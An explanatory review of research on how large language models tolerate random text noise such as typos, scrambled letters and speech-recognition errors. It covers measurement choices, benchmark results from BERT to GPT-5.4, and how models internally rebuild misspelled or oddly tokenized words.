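# Robustness of Large Language Models to Random Text Noise, and Whether Systems Built on Them Inherit It

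## What random text noise is and what it means to withstand it

Text noise is unintended change in writing, such as a mistyped letter, a dropped word, or a letter that a scanner misread. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models, and they often answer correctly even when the question is full of mistakes. Engineers also use these models to build search tools, automatic graders and assistants. Whether those systems also tolerate mistakes depends a good deal on what one counts as noise and how one measures its effect.

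Here is one question in five versions.

| Version | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | complete |
| Keyboard typos | Whixh metal is liqyid at room temperature? | complete |
| Shuffled letters | Wihch mteal is lqiuid at room tmepreature? | complete |
| Missing word | Which metal is at room temperature? | lost |
| Speech-recognition error | Which medal is liquid at room temperature? | recoverable by inference |

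The typos and the shuffled letters leave every word recognisable, so the answer is still mercury. The version without "liquid" has no single answer, since nearly any metal can be at room temperature, whereas dropping "at" would not have changed the meaning. The speech error is harder to recover from than the typos but easier than the missing "liquid". A spelling checker won't flag "medal" because it is a correctly spelled English word, and only the oddity of a liquid medal suggests that the original word was "metal".

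Experimenters have to define which changes preserve meaning, because a model can't be faulted for missing a question whose answer the noise has deleted. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) apply small changes to well-known benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Of the cases they had judged, mostly by a language model and partly by human experts, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether the altered text still meant the same as the original, and for word-level changes it judged the meaning the same 74% of the time. Tran used only six input texts, too few for a firm conclusion, but the lower figure makes sense because a text's meaning can change while its question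 stays answerable.

### Levels and sources

Noise can enter text at the level of the character, word, token or sentence. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model processes as one unit. Software splits the text into tokens before the model processes it, and a typo can change where the splits fall. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all four levels with one instruction to summarize a text. "Following" becomes "follwing" (character), a stray "###" appears mid-sentence (token), "outline" replaces "summarize" (word), and the extra text "true." appears at the end (sentence). The paper presents these edits as attacks, but a program could make the same edits at random, without an attacker.

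Whether noise affects letters or whole words determines what evidence of the original text remains. A model can use the remaining letters to recognise a word with a wrong letter, but it has only the surrounding words to infer a missing one. Extra words remove none of the original text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, at the same severity setting of 0.1, keyboard slips and swapped letters consistently lowered accuracy, while inserted filler words had minimal effect.

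Different sources of noise produce different errors. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists four typing errors: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, an omitted letter and an extra space. Other languages have additional errors, and *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies French writers who leave out accents and apostrophes ("ecole" for "école", "jai" for "j'ai"). Scanning software, or optical character recognition (OCR), confuses similar shapes, so "rn" may come out as "m". Speech recognisers typically choose among real words, so their errors tend to be correctly spelled words that the speaker didn't say.

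Much of the research uses synthetic noise, in which a program imitates one of these sources. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of models that mark student answers, used a software library called nlpaug to produce typos, scanning errors and random extra words. Synthetic noise is easy to produce, and the experimenter can control the exact amount. However, the imitation may be poor, and two programs may imitate the same source differently. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) turns "legal" into "lgal", "elgal" or "lehal" with equal probability. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) would not allow "elgal", because it keeps the first and last letters of each word fixed. It also leaves common function words and words shorter than four letters unchanged. These restrictions are based on psycholinguistic studies, which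 found that people can read words whose interiors are jumbled.

Both studies misspell words at random or by choice, but they use different rules. Tran warns that two results reported as "typos" may describe different edits, and *perturber*, an open-source tool from IBM, is an attempt to end this confusion. It catalogues 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a fixed name and definition, and applies one per call. For the edits that need no language model, the same text, settings and seed (the number that starts the random generator) always give the same output. The catalogue separates "typos", which are plain character-level errors, from "realistic_typos", which follow the way people actually mistype, with doubled keys, common misspellings and missed spaces. Many of the perturbations are not random noise, such as paraphrases written by a language model, emotional appeals placed before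 the question, reorderings of structured data, and instructions hidden from human readers.

### Noise rate

The noise rate is the share of characters, words or tokens that the noise alters, and it means little without its unit. If each letter has a 10% chance of being altered, independently of the others, a word of *n* letters stays intact with probability 0.9^*n*. A five-letter word stays intact about 59% of the time, so about 41% of such words contain at least one error, and about 8% contain two or more. A ten-letter word stays intact only about 35% of the time.

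If the noise instead alters 10% of the words, 90% stay intact, whatever their length. For five-letter words, independent letter errors would leave the same share intact at a letter rate of about 2.1%, so a 10% letter rate is nearly five times as high as the rate that matches 10% word noise. The difference compounds over a sentence. Ten five-letter words all stay intact about once in 200 tries at a 10% letter rate, but about one time in three if each whole word is altered independently with probability 0.1.

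Published studies measure the amount of noise in different units. Yu and colleagues count the share of words modified, aiming for 5% and 10% for typos and missing accents, and half those rates for missing apostrophes, because fewer French words contain an apostrophe. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* places a typo every four, three or two words. At the heaviest of those settings, the same noise affects 50% of the words but only about 10% of the letters in text that averages five letters a word. Gan and colleagues fix the number of edits per question, so four edits change a larger share of a short question than of a long one.

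### Random and adversarial perturbation

A random perturbation is a change to the input made at random under a fixed rule, without regard to how the model will react, while an adversarial perturbation is one that someone chooses because it harms the model's output. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness in deep learning, describes random changes as statistically independent of the input and the model.

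Random noise and adversarial attacks can use the same edits. Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker swap, drop, add or replace an interior letter, trying every possibility until the model's answer changes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), a comparison of methods for training language models, uses the same four edits but applies them to the text once and tests all the models on the same corrupted file, so the edits don't depend on which model is being tested.

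The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Take a text *s* with correct answer *y*, a model *C*, and the set *A(s)* of all altered versions that the rules allow. Write 1[*C(s′)* = *y*] for a score of 1 when the model answers the altered version *s′* correctly and 0 when it does not. Pruthi and colleagues define robustness to an adversary as

average over *s* of ( minimum over *s′* in *A(s)* of 1[*C(s′)* = *y*] ).

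Adversarial robustness scores a text by the model's worst result over a set of changed versions, so a single misleading version brings the score for that text to zero. Robustness to random noise is the average result over the same set, weighted by how likely the noise is to produce each version. Since a minimum never exceeds an average, adversarial robustness is never higher than random robustness over the same changes, and it can be far lower. If each question has 1,000 equally likely typos and 10 of them mislead the model, the model scores 99% under random noise and 0% against an adversary who can search for those 10. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard in between, which requires a correct answer on all but a small, stated share of the possible changes.

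An adversary can search a very large set of variants of a sentence. According to *Robust Encodings* (2020), "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants if each word may take one edit that leaves its first and last letters unchanged. If only one in a million of these misled the model, an adversary would still have about 430 to choose from, while someone picking variants at random would find one about once in a million tries.

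Gan and colleagues compared random edits with edits chosen to mislead a model, using four edits per question from the same list of typing slips. Averaged over three reasoning benchmarks, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell from 50.1% to 47.5% with random edits and to 38.2% with chosen ones. Vicuna-33B fell from 49.8% to 49.2% with random edits and to 40.1% with the edits chosen to mislead Mistral, so at least some harmful typos harm more than one model. Such edits need not confuse people. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One chosen letter change per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, while people still read the intended sentiment in 48 of 50 such reviews.

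Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give a geometric explanation of why a classifier can withstand random noise better than adversarial noise. They treat an input as a point in *d* dimensions and measure how far it must move to cross the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. An adversary moves the point straight towards the boundary. Only about 1/√*d* of a random move's length is in that direction, so a random move must be about √*d* times as long to cross, or 100 times as long in 10,000 dimensions. They prove this for flat and gently curved boundaries. The theorem is only an analogy for text, because a letter can only change into another letter, whereas an image can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

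Some studies that draw noise at random report a harsher measure than the average. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for example, scores the worst of several random draws of each perturbation. If one random typo breaks an answer 1% of the time, the worst of five independent typos breaks it 4.9% of the time, so such scores understate how well a model copes with a single random error. On CodeGen-16B-mono, an older code-writing model, the measured loss grew as the number of draws rose from one to ten. *Beyond Surface Alignment* recommends five as a compromise between the strength of the test and the computation it requires. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) instead criticizes adversarial tests, which it calls "a very specific type of noise" compared with what systems encounter in use.

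### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Robustness is how little a model's accuracy or its individual outputs change when noise is added to the text. The accuracy drop is accuracy on clean text minus accuracy on perturbed text, in percentage points. The flip rate is the share of individual answers that change, whether for better or worse, so the two measures can differ even on a set of ten questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
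|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Noisy text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Accuracy is 70% in both rows, so the accuracy drop is zero, but the answers to questions 6, 7, 8 and 9 have flipped, a flip rate of 40%. The drop is zero because the repaired answers offset the broken ones, while the flip rate counts both. Tran found the same effect in real models, where swaps such as "off" for "of" barely moved average accuracy but changed around fifty answers per model.

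A study that records only whether answers are right or wrong will miss some flips. On question 10, for example, the model might give one wrong answer to the clean text and a different wrong answer to the noisy text. Studies also calculate flip rates using different denominators. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies rewordings rather than typos, reports separate rates for answers that were initially right and those that were initially wrong. In the table, those rates would be two of seven (29%) and two of three (67%). Many models also choose their words partly by chance, so some answers change between two runs on identical text. Faghih and colleagues remove this randomness by using deterministic decoding, under which the same input should always give the same output. Without some such control, an experimenter will blame the noise for flips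 that would have happened anyway.

### Models, components and pipelines

A component is one part of a system, with its own input and output. A pipeline is a system in which one component's output becomes another's input. Chen and colleagues write this as M₁ → M₂ → … → Mₙ. A spoken help service for a factory might chain three components: a speech recogniser, a retriever that finds relevant pages in the manuals, and a language model that writes the answer from those pages. End-to-end accuracy is the accuracy of the final answer.

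Suppose a worker asks this service which metal is liquid at room temperature, and the recogniser transcribes "metal" as "medal". A language model given only this sentence might well infer the right word. But in the pipeline the retriever processes the sentence first, and if it returns pages about medals, the language model has to answer from the wrong material.

This raises two questions about transfer. The first is whether a component made from a language model keeps the model's tolerance of noise. To turn a model into a retriever, for example, engineers train it to convert each text into a list of numbers, and the system treats texts with similar numbers as related. The original model may answer "mercury" to the misspelt question every time, while the same misspelling may change the retriever's numbers enough to rank a different page first.

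The other is whether a system's end-to-end accuracy holds under noise if each component, tested alone, loses little accuracy. When testing one component, the experimenter chooses the noise, such as random typos in 5% of words. But in a pipeline, that component receives whatever the previous one produces, which may be a perfectly spelled sentence about medals.

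## How much noise language models tolerate

### From BERT to GPT-4

In 2021, a single typo could mislead the best language models. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Milad Moradi and Matthias Samwald trained four of them (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo) on clean examples of five tasks, then added noise only to the test examples. The tasks were sorting questions by type, rating the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, scoring the similarity of two sentences, and choosing the sentence that answers a question. With at most one character edit per example, the models lost between 7.8 and 18.4 points on average, depending on the model and the task. BERT's score for sorting questions fell from 90.4 to between 76 and 79 when one letter was inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated. Twenty volunteers, however, judged that 94%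 of the mildly edited examples were still understandable and meant the same, although some contained three edits.

The first typo did most of the harm. BERT's average loss in classifying questions was 15.8 points when Moradi and Samwald allowed one character edit per question, and 18.3 points when they allowed up to four. If each further typo had spoiled the same share of the remaining correct answers, the loss would have been about 48 points. BERT seems to have misclassified some questions after a single typo but could still classify most of the others correctly after several. ELMo, which builds its representation of each word from the word's letters, lost 8.8 points on the same task with one edit, though its score on clean text was lower than BERT's.

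Two years later GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could restore far more heavily damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) collected 418 sentences from news quizzes published from March to August 2023, too recent for the models to have memorised. They shuffled the letters inside each word in three ways: keeping the first and last letters in place, keeping only the first, or shuffling all of them. They then asked five leading models to restore the sentences. GPT-4 could turn "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna" back into "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament".

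To score the results, Cao and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. Summed over all the sentences,

recovery rate = 1 − (distance from restored text to original) / (distance from scrambled text to original).

GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95% for all three kinds of shuffling. The other models came fairly close when the first and last letters stayed in place, but fell well behind when every letter moved. A 95% recovery rate can still leave a few wrong letters in many of the sentences, so it is not the share of sentences restored perfectly. When only 20% of the words were scrambled, GPT-4's rate fell below 95%, probably because a lightly scrambled sentence starts out close to the original, so each remaining error counts for more.

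Restoring a sentence on request is an unusual task, so Cao and colleagues also had the models answer 346 questions from scrambled passages. They scored each model on a scale from 0%, its accuracy when random letters replaced the words of the passage, to 100%, its accuracy with the clean passage. With every word scrambled, GPT-4 scored 87.8%. It therefore lost about an eighth of the benefit of having the passage, which is a small loss for text that most people would struggle to read, but a larger one than the near-perfect restorations might suggest. The damage was also limited, because shuffling keeps every letter and Cao and colleagues left the numerals alone.

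Later work found the same tolerance in more models. *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with more than 20 ways of reordering, inserting and deleting letters, words and sentences. Accuracy usually fell slightly, and the models used more tokens. They had the most difficulty with complex logical tasks such as mathematics. GPT-4 scored 0.2 to 2.2% higher on some scrambled yes-or-no questions, but gains that small could be due to chance.

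Gan and colleagues tested models that reason step by step. Four random edits per question cost Mistral-7B 4.5 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but less than 2 points on each of two broader benchmarks. Gemma-7B lost nothing on GSM8K (39.9% clean, 40.3% with random typos). In one of their examples, after "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas", a model reversed the relation between this year's and last year's figures and carried the mistake into later steps. GPT-4 lost only 2 to 4 points even with typos chosen to mislead Mistral. Gan and colleagues concluded that typos hardly matter once a model comprehends text as well as people do, but results from 2026 suggest that this was premature.

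### Typos in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. A program imitated typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages. It replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, added a letter, dropped one, or swapped two letters typed with different hands. It put more typos in longer words. It left numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, because a typo in a number would change the problem. The program made 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words in the questions and none in the instructions.

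Accuracy held up well on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed at 10 typos per 100 words, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70. On reading comprehension, Qwen fell from just over 50% to about 45% at the lightest noise setting. Accuracy fell further on mathematics. On grade-school problems, Qwen dropped from about 40% to 27% at 70 typos per 100 words, and Gemma models trained to follow instructions dropped from about 48% to 33% at 40. Accuracy also declined on 60 much harder problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

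Part of the contrast between inference and mathematics comes from scoring. A model that guesses among three answers is right a third of the time, so accuracy on inference has little room to fall, whereas a guess at a sum is almost always wrong. Zhao and colleagues give detailed figures for one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in four languages. As typos rose from 10 to 70 per 100 words, its accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% on mathematics. The model therefore lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on inference, but only 28% on mathematics. Inference holds up better under light noise, but under the heaviest noise this model scored only about 10 percentage points above guessing on it.

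Zhao and colleagues also found that putting up to five worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy for the Gemma and Qwen models, but the gap between clean and noisy questions stayed about the same. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base models they came from, but they often lost at least as many points to typos.

### Health and enterprise tasks

Results from health care look more reassuring. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a BERT model for medical text. All three judged the sentiment of tweets and classified medical abstracts by type of disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The noise consisted of typos, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and redaction (removed words). In 151 of 270 comparisons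 with the clean text, the score either improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. In 15, it fell by more than half.

Joshi often scored the same answers in three or four ways, for instance by accuracy and by precision, so those 270 comparisons are not all separate tests. Counting only one score for each set of answers leaves 72 comparisons.

| Noise | Improved | Stable | Worse | Fell by more than half |
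|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The share that was stable or improved stays at 56%, but the share that improved falls from 14% to 7%. All four collapses came from redaction, which is consistent with the example of the missing word "liquid". Stability also depends on the model. GPT was the least steady of the three, accounting for 34 of the 38 improvements and 12 of the 15 collapses in the full set of 270. The noise rates are hard to compare with those of other studies because Joshi gives the typo levels of 10%, 30% and 50% as shares of characters, yet the procedure selects words and then alters 20% to 50% of the letters in each.

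Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, report losses of up to 40 percentage points from minor changes. They gave 11 models the kind of work an IT help desk does, such as summarizing support cases, answering questions from documents and filling in forms. They then altered the prompts in five ways and had GPT 4.1 compare most of the answers with the originals. Their robustness score is

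1 − (share of answers whose content changed) × (share of those whose quality also changed).

If the content changes in 50 of 100 answers, and the quality changes in 15 of those 50, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 points. The score also falls when an answer gets better, so it is closer to a flip rate than to a drop in accuracy. When Bogavelli and colleagues ran each unaltered prompt twice, the average score was 94.3 rather than 100, because answers vary even without noise.

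The 40-point loss, which has little to do with typos, appears to be Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 92.8 to 53.4 when the material was in one language and the answer had to be in another. The models lost an average of 8.8 points in the category closest to random noise, which covers spelling, spacing, punctuation and capitals but also paraphrase and tone. GPT 5.2 lost 2.6 points there and Llama 3.1 8B lost 16.7.

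### When typos raise the score

The blog post *Adding Typos Made Haiku’s Accuracy Go Up* tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, with typos added. At the highest typo rate, 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, a large model, but rose by 22% for Haiku, a small one.

Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased, so there was no sign that its performance improved through extra effort, as students' recall sometimes does when a text is in an awkward font. The improvement appeared in both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 but not in small Gemini, GPT, Qwen or Llama models, so typos don't seem to help small models in general. On two sets of difficult reasoning and science questions, Haiku got worse with typos, as one would expect.

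The grading program caused the rise in Haiku's score. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program graded only the last. As the typos increased, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of its answers, so the program graded more of the code that solved the task. Counting every block eliminated the rise. Adjusting the grader alone could move Haiku's score from 31% to 53%.

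So a change in accuracy under noise can come from the form of the answer as well as from the model's understanding. The same fault could also make a model look fragile because noise changed its formatting. Noise can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to grading. Joshi describes a medical abstract about gallbladder cancer whose official label was "digestive system disease". The model called it a tumour, which is a reasonable answer, but the benchmark marked it wrong. When noise damaged the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", it removed the evidence for that answer, so the model gave the official label and its score went up.

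The post also puts the human typo rate at about 3% and finds that models are mostly robust up to that level. Its sample sentences suggest that this is a percentage of letters. If so, a 3% rate damages about one in seven five-letter words, and a 16% rate damages more than half. The lightest settings in many studies, which damage around 10% of words, are therefore close to ordinary careless typing, while settings of 50% or 70% are far outside it.

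### What predicts tolerance

How much noise a model tolerates depends a good deal on the task, apparently because tasks differ in whether the rest of the text can make up for the damaged part. A film review usually shows its sentiment in several places, but a word problem may give each quantity only once. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* traces most failures on GSM8K to damaged numbers. If noise turns 48 into 84, the result is a valid problem with a different answer, so some of the reported weakness in mathematics comes from lost information. Damaged numbers don't explain all of it, because accuracy also fell in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, who protected the numbers from noise.

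Studies disagree about whether larger models are more robust. Zhao and colleagues say both that size does not guarantee robustness and that larger models are more robust. Their figures for 10 typos per 100 words can support either conclusion. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, but both lost a little over 2 points, because the smallest had a clean score of about 24 and the largest about 61. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% of their clean scores, while the one in between lost 8.2%.

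Bogavelli and colleagues found that larger models were more robust than smaller ones in the same family. GPT 5.2 scored 91.0 overall, against 84.4 for the small GPT 5 Nano. Size was a poor predictor of robustness across families. Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 8 billion parameters, scored almost 20 points apart, and Ministral also beat a model with 120 billion. Training probably accounts for much of that difference, but we can't tell from these comparisons which part of the training was responsible.

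A model that scores high on clean text may still tolerate noise poorly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 open models recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant or similar system. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text (71.8%), but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The test used 500 examples and one random draw of the noise, so the factor of nine is rough.

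The effect of typos also depends on the language. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 10 typos per 100 words lowered Gemma's score by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but raised it slightly in English. OLMo, whose training text was mostly English, lost 15.8% in Russian and 3.0% in English. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. Qwen fits this pattern less well. It lost 17.5% in Bengali, but its loss was larger in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%). The tasks also varied by language, which could account for some of the differences.

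In some writing systems, a typo can do a kind of damage that it can't do in English. Korean combines its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, so one wrong letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in single jamo lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, even for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. When the experimenters redrew the errors, the average moved by at most 0.07 points, so it made little difference which syllables the noise hit.

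The kind of noise can matter more than the amount. In the test of 41 models, writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm and missing punctuation did almost none, while swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by about 2 points. Typos were the most harmful of the four changes, and their effect varied the most from model to model. Extra words have been fairly harmless since the BERT era. Repeating a word lowered BERT's score for sorting questions from 90.4 to 89.3, whereas deleting one lowered it to 75.1.

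Two kinds of typos can do very different amounts of harm at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues compared realistic typos, based on the keyboard layout, with cruder ones that ignored it. At 70 typos per 100 words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems with the realistic typos and 12.0% with the crude ones. Even 40 crude typos per 100 words did more harm than 70 realistic ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because their training text contains them. The gap was much smaller in reading comprehension (61.9% against 56.2%), possibly because the crude typos also changed numbers in the mathematics problems. Either way, a test that scatters letters at random may underestimate how well a model copes with real typing.

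The effect of noise also depends on which part of the prompt is damaged. Cao and colleagues tested models on algebra problems that came with worked examples. Scrambling every word of the question lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 52.8% to 29.9%, but when they scrambled the worked examples instead, its accuracy was 54.7%. GPT-4 lost less than 3 points with the question scrambled and nothing with the examples scrambled. Noise in the instruction also seems to do little harm. Gan and colleagues applied an existing attack that misspells words in the instruction, and it lowered three models' scores by about 0.1 points on average. A model can often work out what a damaged instruction asks for from the rest of the prompt, but the facts in a question usually appear nowhere else.

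Reordering parts of the prompt hurts many models more than spelling and similar edits do. When Bogavelli and colleagues changed the order of the instructions and the material, without changing the words themselves, the average score fell by 18 points, about twice as much as for those edits. This average is less certain than the others because the results for two of the models varied widely between runs.

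### The newest models tested

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tests OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most recent frontier model in these studies, alongside older and smaller models. The noise was one typo in each of 10% of the words, either a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key or two adjacent letters swapped. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four benchmarks: two of common sense, one of reading comprehension, and GSM8K.

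| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to neighbouring-key typos with reasoning switched off and 14.7 points when it reasoned at length, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to notice and correct typos. GPT-4o, a much older model, lost 8.0 points, so these results give no sign that two years of progress reduced the damage. Romanou and colleagues also found losses in Claude Opus 4.5 and in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

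The exact sizes of these losses should be treated with caution. In the main results of *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapping letters in 10% of the words reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a separate experiment with 500 questions, at the same nominal rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. Losses of 28 points and 1 point can't both be typical of the same model under the same noise. Gan and colleagues also found a smaller loss from random edits. Their four edits were similar in number to the four or five words that make up roughly 10% of a GSM8K question, yet Mistral-7B lost 4.5 points in their test and 12 to 20 in the later one. The two studies used slightly different versions of the model, and the earlier one counted doubled letters and extra spaces among its typos, which may do less harm.

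Differences between the tests can explain why GPT-4 unscrambled text well while GPT-5.4 did worse with ordinary typos. Cao and colleagues told GPT-4 that the letters were scrambled, asked it to repair them, and kept the numerals intact. In the later test, GPT-5.4 had to solve a problem, and a typo could corrupt a number that the model couldn't infer from the rest of the text. A model that can restore a sentence when asked may not do so correctly while solving a problem.

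No study covered here tests the models that followed later in 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Research in this area tends to lag behind the frontier because small open models take little compute to run and are easy to examine. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026), for instance, tests typos in 10%, 30% and 50% of words, but on 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Tests of frontier models also tend to limit their reasoning. Bogavelli and colleagues used the lowest setting available, and the experiment with Haiku ran with extended thinking off. Many people now use these models with reasoning on, but the evidence on random typos in that setting is little more than the one comparison with GPT-5.4.

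## How a model recovers meaning from damaged words

### What a typo does to the tokens

A typo changes a word's tokens as well as its spelling. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, use byte-pair encoding. This method builds a vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, so a common word such as "young" gets its own token. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text. A stray "e" turns "young" into "youneg", which has no token of its own, so the tokenizer cuts it into "you" and "neg".

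In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the word that fits a definition. For example, the answer for "a young swan" is "cygnet". To give the same answer for "a youneg swan", a model has to recover "young" from the tokens "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to youth.

A typo can put a wrong letter in a word and also replace a familiar token with two that rarely occur together. Experimenters can study the effect of the broken tokens separately by giving a model correctly spelled words cut in unusual places, such as "young" cut into "y" and "oung". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. With random cuts, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B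 kept 73.1%. With one token per character, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

Larger models lose less accuracy when words are split into unusual tokens. Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested the Qwen3 family on the word problems of GSM8K. Qwen3-30B scored 94.1% with normal tokens, 93.5% with the text cut into tokens at random, and 91.4% with one token per character. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0% with one token per character. No Qwen3 model with 4 billion or more parameters lost more than 6.4 points, so most of the harm typos do to a large model must come from the altered letters rather than from the unusual tokens.

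Splitting text into tokens in unusual ways can even improve a model's performance. Giving each character its own token raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for identifying what code does from 68.6% to 82.9%, perhaps because it gave the model more direct access to the spelling.

Models seem to treat correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens as if they were misspelled. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B one such word and a misspelled word, and asked which was misspelled. The model was right 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But when they asked it to repeat an unusually split word and correct any typos, it gave the right word 92.0% of the time.

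The base version of the same model, which has learned only to continue text, repeated 90.8% of the words correctly. But when given a whole question as single characters, base models answered in garbled English, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models recover the meaning but continue in the style of apparently misspelled text, while later training teaches models to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. A small model they trained learned to do this only if markers separated the question from the answer. Without the markers, the share of common English words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. Garbled output is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to recover the input.

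### Rebuilding the word layer by layer

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a state, which is a long list of numbers. Attention updates this state with information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network also adds information stored in the model's parameters. If the model recovers "young" from the tokens "you" and "neg", the state of "neg" should come to resemble the state that "young" would have had.

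In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, recovers words that have been split. They took words that are normally a single token, cut them into pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and compared the last piece's internal state at each layer with the model's vocabulary entries. By layer 15, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. The share then declined, possibly because the later layers shift to predicting the next token.

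A repeat of the test used typos made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. The share of words recovered rose and fell across the layers in the same way, but peaked at about 40%. Counting a word as recovered if it matched at any layer raises the figures to 93% for cut words and 66% for typos. These figures may understate recovery, since a model could use the right meaning without ever producing a state whose closest match is the original word.

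The model appears to rebuild a word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of the word attends heavily to the earlier pieces, and after that it attends to them little. The feed-forward networks then supply the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested the second step by splitting words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleting the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of the layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

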